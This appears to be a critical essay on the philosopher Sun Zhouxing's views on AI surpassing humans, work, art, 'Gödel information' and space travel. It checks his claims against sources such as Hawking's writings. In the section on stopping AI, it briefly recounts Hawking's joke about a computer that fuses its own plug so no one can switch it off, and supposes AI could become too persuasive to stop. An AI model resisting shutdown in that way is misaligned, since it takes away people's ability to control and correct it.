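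The remaining concern is the loss of what made life valuable. Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would eventually exhaust anyone's reasons for living. His example was a 342-year-old opera heroine who has become bored and cold. Sun seems to share this concern. He told Su that people need to prepare for an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代) by finding new sources of meaning. This position is more moderate than the one in the book, because it assumes that people will still exist and may be able to overcome their boredom.

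### What Hawking said

In Jiang's account, the claim about immortality is backed by a prediction attributed to Stephen Hawking that robots would cause humanity's death within a hundred years. Sun repeated the prediction in the interview reprinted by 机器人全球资讯 and gave the date as around 2100.

Hawking's recorded words are different. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that he told a London conference in May 2015 that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years, and that people would then need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with their own. In a BBC interview a few months earlier, quoted on the web page *Stephen Hawking on A.I.*, he said that full AI "could" bring about the end of the human race, and he gave no date.

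The version Sun uses combines the date from one remark with the disaster from the other and changes "could" to "will". Journalists had already made some of these changes. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* said that humanity had just 100 years left before the machines took over.

Hawking set out his considered view in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). He says that computers are "likely" to overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years if their speed and memory keep doubling every eighteen months. He adds that nothing in human history would have turned out better, or else worse, than the arrival of such an AI. He feared that humans "would be superseded", but he meant this as a warning for people to act on.

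Hawking's reasoning also supports Sun less than the famous line suggests. He saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and no difference in kind between the worm's brain and a human one. He concluded that a computer could in principle match a human mind. This implies that nothing in living bodies is beyond the reach of computation. In the longer quotation that Tech Monitor printed, he added that genetic engineering might also raise human intelligence, though more slowly. Sun usually presents AI and biotechnology as working together to remake people, while Hawking expected AI to advance faster.

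### Sun's forecast of November 2026

By late 2026 Sun no longer relied on Hawking's authority to make a bold forecast. In an interview with Su on the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, he said that AI would inevitably surpass humans in every respect, physical as well as intellectual, unless people decided to stop it. He added that being surpassed could also be a liberation, since writing and painting are tiring.

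The evidence for intellect is strong, though METR's tests of judgment show that the process is incomplete. The evidence for the body is different. Machines have been stronger than people since the steam engine, but a time horizon for software tasks does not measure whether a robot can nurse a patient or repair an old roof. Su reports that Sun himself makes exceptions, saying that AI still cannot replace human emotion, lived experience or bodily memory.

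Sun also said that AI can create. He had seen AI-assisted oil paintings from a project that used a database of 600,000 pictures and was guided by Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University. He thought the paintings immature but was impressed that AI could combine the single viewpoint of Western perspective with the shifting viewpoints of Chinese painting. He argued that generation brings variation and chance, so AI can surprise people and is in that sense "alive". On this view, AI is already making art if art consists of surprising change.

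That "if" is too weak a condition for art, since dice also produce variation and chance, and nobody exhibits the results as creative work. Philosophers usually require that a creative work also be valuable. By that standard, the proof that came out that day was better evidence for Sun than the paintings, because it was both new and, to mathematicians, enormously valuable. But Claude found it together with a mathematician, so it is an example of joint creation.

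Sun's other example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professionals thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to Sun, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from the move that AI has creativity and intuition. Sun goes further and says that the move cannot be explained without consciousness.

AlphaGo's move has an ordinary explanation. The program had learned from millions of positions which moves tend to win, and it searched ahead from the current position. The move alone does not show whether the program thinks. Kissinger cited the same program's unprecedented moves and concluded that such machines do not think at all.

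Sun moves from what AI can do to whether it has a mind, which is the question Searle meant by "strong AI". He tries to connect the two by defining self-consciousness as feedback on one's own behaviour. Even a thermostat has that to a small degree, so the definition is too broad to settle whether an AI is aware of anything.

He was more tentative about whether humans are entitled to judge AI. He told Su that two natural humans can judge each other fairly because they can empathise, but that people may not be entitled to judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful. He admitted that he had not thought this through.

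The answer depends on what people are judging. Checking whether an answer is correct often takes far less ability than finding it. The Lean checkers are simple programs compared with Claude, and experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis beforehand. Sun's doubt is more serious when the question is whether AI is conscious, though the obstacle there is how different AI is from people, not how powerful it is. People are entitled to judge whether AI is good for them because they have to live with the result, just as a patient who knows much less medicine than the surgeon may still refuse the operation.

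Sun is not consistent in his own doubt either. He told Su that he was planning an exhibition of unlabelled works by painters and by AI so that viewers could compare them, which makes sense only if viewers can judge.

### Fate with an exception

In the interview that 机器人全球资讯 reprinted, Sun said no force could now resist technology. In November 2026 he said AI would surpass humans "unless we decide to stop it". Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because if people can decide to stop AI, they can resist technology.

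He could reconcile them by saying that technology as a whole is unstoppable but one branch of it can be stopped. People might halt the most powerful AI and keep their phones, power stations and medicine. But AI is his main example of technology's rule, so this would make his claim about fate much less alarming. He could also mean that no individual can resist but humanity together can. His "we" would then need institutions able to act for it, and he names none.

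Sun probably mentioned stopping as a logical possibility that he does not expect anyone to act on, since he also told Su in the interview that nothing can be done about AI overtaking humans and that people must accept losing manual work to it. Even so, his claim is better with the exception, because it is then a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. The pace of progress since 2020 supports that forecast, but no amount of progress in AI could show that intervention is impossible.

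The exception may also be temporary. Hawking wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. He ended his chapter with a joke about a computer that is asked whether there is a God, answers "There is now," and fuses its own plug so that no one can turn it off. If AI came to surpass people in every respect, including strategy and persuasion, a decision to stop it might come too late. On that view, Sun's statement about stopping could be true now and his statement about fate could become true later. Sun has not said when that change would come.

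## What people can still do, and how the book was received in China

Most of Sun's practical advice assumes that nobody will stop AI. In the interview that 机器人全球资讯 reprinted, he rejects both constant worry about AI and cheering for it. He gives himself two reminders. The first is to stay open, which includes tolerating contradictions, and the second is to relax, which for him means not wanting too much too quickly. One contradiction in his own life is that he tells children to stay off their phones but cannot limit his own use.

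Sun also thinks every citizen has a duty to speak about technology, so he isn't advising people to do nothing. He argues that technology no longer belongs to a few specialists, because anyone with a phone can quickly learn about the latest advance and respond to it. But governments and companies may still ignore what people say, and Sun does not explain how public discussion would turn into decisions.

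Sun also gives up too early on the law, which people can already use. Asked about artists who accuse AI firms of copying their styles, he doubted that such complaints could succeed, because the artists probably could not find a "subject" to hold responsible. But companies run these systems, and courts can hold companies responsible. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI firm liable after its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Sun's doubt is more justified for style, which copyright generally does not protect, though legislators could change that.

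### Jobs, income and idle time

Sun observes that the public fears losing its jobs, while scholars also fear that machines will wipe out natural humans. He expects repetitive work, such as on assembly lines and at cash desks, to disappear first, along with work that consists mainly of calculating and weighing things up, such as accounting, valuation and programming. He repeats an estimate that AI will replace 80% of jobs and says this will happen, though he does not know when.

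His examples are teachers and bank tellers, of whom he says China has two or three million. He taught one course in person for seven or eight years, to about 1,000 students in all. When it went online, 50,000 people a year enrolled, nearly 400 times his yearly average in person, and he stopped teaching it. But a recording, not AI, replaced him, and most of those 50,000 people would never have sat in his lecture hall, so few teachers lost students to him. Bank tellers are a better example, though their history is more complicated than he suggests. In the United States, their number kept growing for decades after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. It fell later, when customers moved online, which is the cause Sun gives.

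By November 2026 Sun was blunter. He told Su that he does not believe the technology bosses who promise that new jobs will appear, as they did after earlier industrial revolutions, because this time the replacement is complete. Economists argue that even if AI did everything better than people, computing power would still be limited, and people would find work where using it was least worthwhile. But nothing guarantees that such work would pay enough to live on, so Sun's worry remains.

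He therefore asks who will support the unemployed and how society should redistribute its wealth. He says that welfare states have already prepared and that he believes China is preparing too. He is probably too confident about the welfare states, because most of them depend heavily on taxes and contributions from wages, which would shrink just as the need for support grew. He names no tax or benefit that could fill the gap. Still, the question is an advance on his article on Marx, where he expected technology to bring society close to Marx's ideal. It implies that people will have to work out for themselves how to share the wealth.

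Sun's other question is how to organise a life of leisure for everyone. He wants philosophers and artists to plan for long lives, invent new kinds of enjoyment and meet spiritual needs. John Maynard Keynes foresaw much the same problem in 1930, predicting that within a century people would work 15 hours a week and struggle to fill their time. Rich countries became about as productive as he expected, but most of their workers still work about twice those hours, so greater wealth does not automatically bring leisure.

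Free time can also harm people who have not chosen it. In the early 1930s the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The unemployed villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, although they had far more time to read. They were also poor and anxious, so the study cannot show how people with a secure income would live. But it suggests that Sun is right to treat income and purpose as separate problems.

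### Art judged by its ideas

Sun thinks art can supply some of that purpose, but only if artists stop competing on skill. He told Su that AI will inevitably surpass handmade art in technique and that artists should ask whether they have a great idea that can move people. He cites Joseph Kosuth, an American artist who argued in the 1960s that art is essentially conceptual. Kosuth's best-known work, which took almost no manual skill to make, is a chair shown with a photograph of it and a dictionary definition of "chair".

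Sun wants art schools to change accordingly. He complains that Chinese students are still copying pictures in their third year at university. He thinks people without training could make good art too, though training may give an artist finer perception. He calls the wider task for the humanities "designing ideas" (观念设计). For example, someone who makes a film with a video generator still needs a good story.

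Artistic ideas may be no safer from AI than brushwork. A language model can propose a hundred stories in a few minutes. The painter Sun Yao (孙尧), whom Su interviewed together with Sun Zhouxing, said that the artistic ideas AI produces may well go beyond the limits of human imagination. Sun Zhouxing had explained in the earlier interview why originality was getting harder. Artists used to feel original because they did not know of anyone who had done the same thing, but AI draws on far more work than any one person can know.

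The work that Sun praises most does not fit his advice very well either. In *1000 Gestalten*, performed before the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017, about a thousand people covered in clay walked through the city like zombies. Sun says it moved him deeply, and he reads it as a protest against politics under technological domination. The idea is simple. The work was moving because a thousand people turned up and performed it, which no image generator could have done for them.

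Sun also says that generative AI makes the process of creating a work something to look at, so viewers no longer judge only the finished object. This helps human artists more than he notices, because if the process matters, viewers have a reason to care whether a person struggled with a canvas for a month or a program produced the same picture in seconds.

Sun Zhouxing expects handcraft to revive within five to ten years, because life in virtual worlds is weakening people's hands. A similar revival took place in Victorian Britain, where William Morris and his followers returned to handmade furniture and textiles in reaction to factory goods, but their work was so expensive that mostly the rich bought it. A guest at the opening of Sun Yao's exhibition also feared that art would become the refined hobby of a few. Sun Yao answered that society would first have to find a way to support people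 without commerce, so the future of art depends on the unanswered question about income.

### Gödel information

At the same opening, Sun asked whether there is anything that digits cannot express. If not, he said, the art business is "over". He had already given an answer that summer, in a keynote on "Humans and AI Technology" at the seventeenth Fudan philosophy conference in Shanghai. According to a Wenhui newspaper report that 上观新闻 carried on 2 July 2026, he was looking for AI's "last remainder" (最后的剩余), the part of human life that AI cannot enter.

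Sun borrowed his answer from Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for his work on brain-computer interfaces. Nicolelis distinguishes Shannon information, which can be put into digital form, from Gödel information, which he thinks cannot because it exists in the continuous processes and biochemical interactions of a living body. Sun described Gödel information as the information of lived experience and gave art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as examples. He called Nicolelis's idea the scientific world's most favourable defence of natural humans.

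On 8 July, 上观新闻 published a second short report, on what Sun said about learning. According to the report, "cognitive outsourcing", or handing mental work such as reading and writing to machines, extends human abilities but makes the brain shrink. Sun wants people to hold on to questioning, imagination and presentiment (a sense of what is coming), and he calls art and philosophy humanity's last refuge. People do lose skills they stop using, but the report gives no evidence that their brains literally shrink.

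### Can a computer reproduce a continuous process?

A process can be continuous and still be reproduced by a digital machine. A compact disc stores music, a continuous wave of air pressure, as 44,100 measurements a second for each channel. A theorem that Shannon helped establish shows that a signal with no frequencies above a certain limit can be rebuilt exactly from measurements taken at more than twice that limit. The disc rounds each measurement, which loses some detail. But every physical signal contains noise, and detail much finer than the noise is of no use to a listener or a nerve cell.

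Shannon's theory even measures how much information a continuous signal can carry. In the 1948 paper that Sun cites as one of the beginnings of digital civilisation, Shannon gave the formula

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If a nerve signal had a range of 1,000 hertz and 1,000 times the power of the noise, it could carry about 10,000 bits a second, far less than a phone uses to play a song. The capacity would be infinite only if there were no noise at all, and bodies are warm, wet and noisy.

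Biologists have long simulated continuous processes in the body. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. Huxley solved them in small steps on a hand-cranked calculator and predicted that the impulse would travel at 18.8 metres a second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2.

Simulating a whole brain is far harder. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and their chemistry matters as well as their wiring. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986 and were still trying to reproduce the animal's behaviour decades later. Small errors in a simulation can also grow, so a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original. It could still be a good simulation of a human being, because a person who had slept an hour longer would have had different thoughts too. These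 difficulties are reasons to expect slow progress, but they do not establish Nicolelis's claim that success is impossible.

Citing Kurt Gödel does not provide one. In 1931 he proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued that the mind is not a computer because people can see that such statements are true. But people can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules of their own thinking, if it follows any. The theorem is also about proofs, so it has no direct bearing on whether a computer can simulate a cell.

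Sun can make the more modest claim that a program might predict every stroke a painter makes and still feel nothing, just as, in Searle's example, a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. This depends on whether feeling requires living tissue, which nobody knows. The claim fits Sun's phrase "lived experience" and would hold even if the simulation were perfect. But it covers only the painter's experience, since a machine without feelings could still produce the painting.

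### Does AI art undermine the defence?

Art is an awkward example of something that cannot be digitised, because so many works already exist in digital form. Sun told Su that text, images and sound have all become digital in the past forty years, leaving only one medium. His own translations of Heidegger can be stored in a file without losing a word. If art and philosophy contain something that cannot be digitised, it must be in the making or reading of the works.

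His view that AI also creates makes the difficulty worse. He supported it with Conway's Game of Life, which he thinks shows that algorithms may be able to create life. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either "alive" or "dead". A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce a variety of shapes that surprised even mathematicians, including some that crawl across the grid and others that send out new shapes forever.

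Each square in the game has only two possible states, and the same starting pattern always gives the same result. If surprising change is enough for art, as Sun suggested to Su, then art can consist entirely of Shannon information, and it cannot be what remains beyond AI's reach.

Sun can keep the defence if he drops art as an example and relies on the experience of making it. He moved towards this when he told Su that scholars in the humanities must work out what cannot be digitised or calculated. Sun Yao described such an experience when he spoke of struggling with the canvas and feeling drawn into it. That experience gives people a reason to paint even if AI paints better, much as people still run although cars are faster, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will buy their paintings.

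### From two values to three

In the Fudan lecture, Sun also called for the move from two-valued to three-valued thinking that he later discussed with Su. This cannot work as a way out of the digital world, because a code with three symbols is just as digital as one with two. Setun, a three-valued computer that Soviet engineers built in 1958, came no closer to lived experience than a two-valued one. It was an ordinary digital machine whose basic unit held about 1.58 bits instead of one.

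Three-valued logic handles "I don't know" less neatly than Sun implies. In a standard version, by the American logician Stephen Kleene, a statement can be true, false or undetermined. If nobody knows whether it is raining in Hangzhou, "it is raining" is undetermined, and so is "it is raining or it is not raining". But the second statement must be true, because it is either raining or not, even if nobody knows which.

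The proposal works better as advice for living. Under it, people would leave a question open when they lack the evidence to settle it, which fits Sun's call for openness. The same advice would also apply to some of his own forecasts, such as the one about 80% of jobs.

### Reviews of the book

The book seems to have attracted little published discussion. Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai news magazine, ran Jiang's notice in its books pages on 1 March 2021, with support from a Shanghai fund for arts criticism. Jiang presents technology and the future as a philosophical puzzle and mostly retells Sun's argument. He ends by asking, without answering, what philosophy can do at such a moment. He criticizes nothing, not even the line attributed to Hawking, which a reviewer could have checked.

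Jiang quotes Sun's remarks at a discussion meeting in late November 2020, the month the book came out, but names no other speaker. A limited search for accounts of that meeting, reviews in The Paper and Wenhui, and academic criticism found nothing else on the book. The search did not cover Guangming Daily or China Reading Weekly by name, so further reviews may well exist. Wang and Wang's survey of Chinese Heidegger scholarship, the closest thing to an academic response, describes the book but does not test its forecasts.

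Sun's talks have received more attention than the book. Su's profile of 29 November 2026 refers to "a series of works" without naming the book, and neither report of the Fudan lecture mentions it.

### Leaving the earth or dwelling on it

Sun had something closer to a real debate with Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua University. The two spoke at the UCCA art centre in Beijing on 25 November 2023, in a series organised by UCCA and the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University. They discussed whether people should head into space or learn to dwell on the earth. This is close to the book's subject, although the account of the event in the Berggruen Institute's *Rupture and Reconstruction* does not mention the book.

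Wu began with Copernicus, who made travel to other worlds conceivable by making the earth one planet among others. In the older Greek picture, the heavens and the earth were different in kind, so nobody could seriously think of such a trip. Wu disagrees with Freud that this discovery humbled humanity. To picture the planets circling the sun, people had to imagine a view from outside the earth, and this gave them a new confidence in their own will. But the discovery also led to a physics in which every place is alike and nothing has meaning of its own. Wu's remedy for the resulting nihilism is to recover a sense of the earth as a place to live. He thinks that the farther people travel from the earth, the more they may feel drawn to it, as astronauts do.

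Sun dated the Anthropocene from 1945 and called it a "non-Anthropocene", because it destroys the organic, embodied human being. He blamed four technologies: nuclear weapons and energy, AI, biotechnology and endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. Nobody releases these chemicals to redesign the species, so Sun evidently does not limit the threat to deliberate engineering.

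Sun Zhouxing saw two ways forward, digital existence and space travel, and argued that the first leads to the second. If life can be expressed as data, it no longer needs a body, and space travel becomes a matter of computation just as the earth becomes harder to live on. He concluded that leaving the earth may be inevitable, even if people do so reluctantly.

Wu and Sun agreed that leaving and returning are entangled, and both connected modern technology with nihilism, but they differed over which direction to stress. Wu was asking how people can find meaning and Sun was asking where technology is heading, so both could be right. People might leave the earth and then miss it badly.

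Sun's forecast is the weaker of the two positions. A program could travel more easily than a body because it needs no air or food, but that isn't a reason to go. Computers need power, cooling and spare parts, which are much easier to get on Earth. The case is weaker still for people with bodies, because even a badly overheated Earth would have air and water that Mars lacks.

His later use of Gödel information also counts against the route into space that he described in Beijing. That route relies on "dataism", the view that the same mathematics covers biochemical and electronic processes, so that life could continue without a body. But in the Fudan lecture he defended natural humans by arguing that digital computation cannot capture everything in a living body. If he is right, a program sent to the stars would lack part of the human being, which would strengthen Wu's case for staying.
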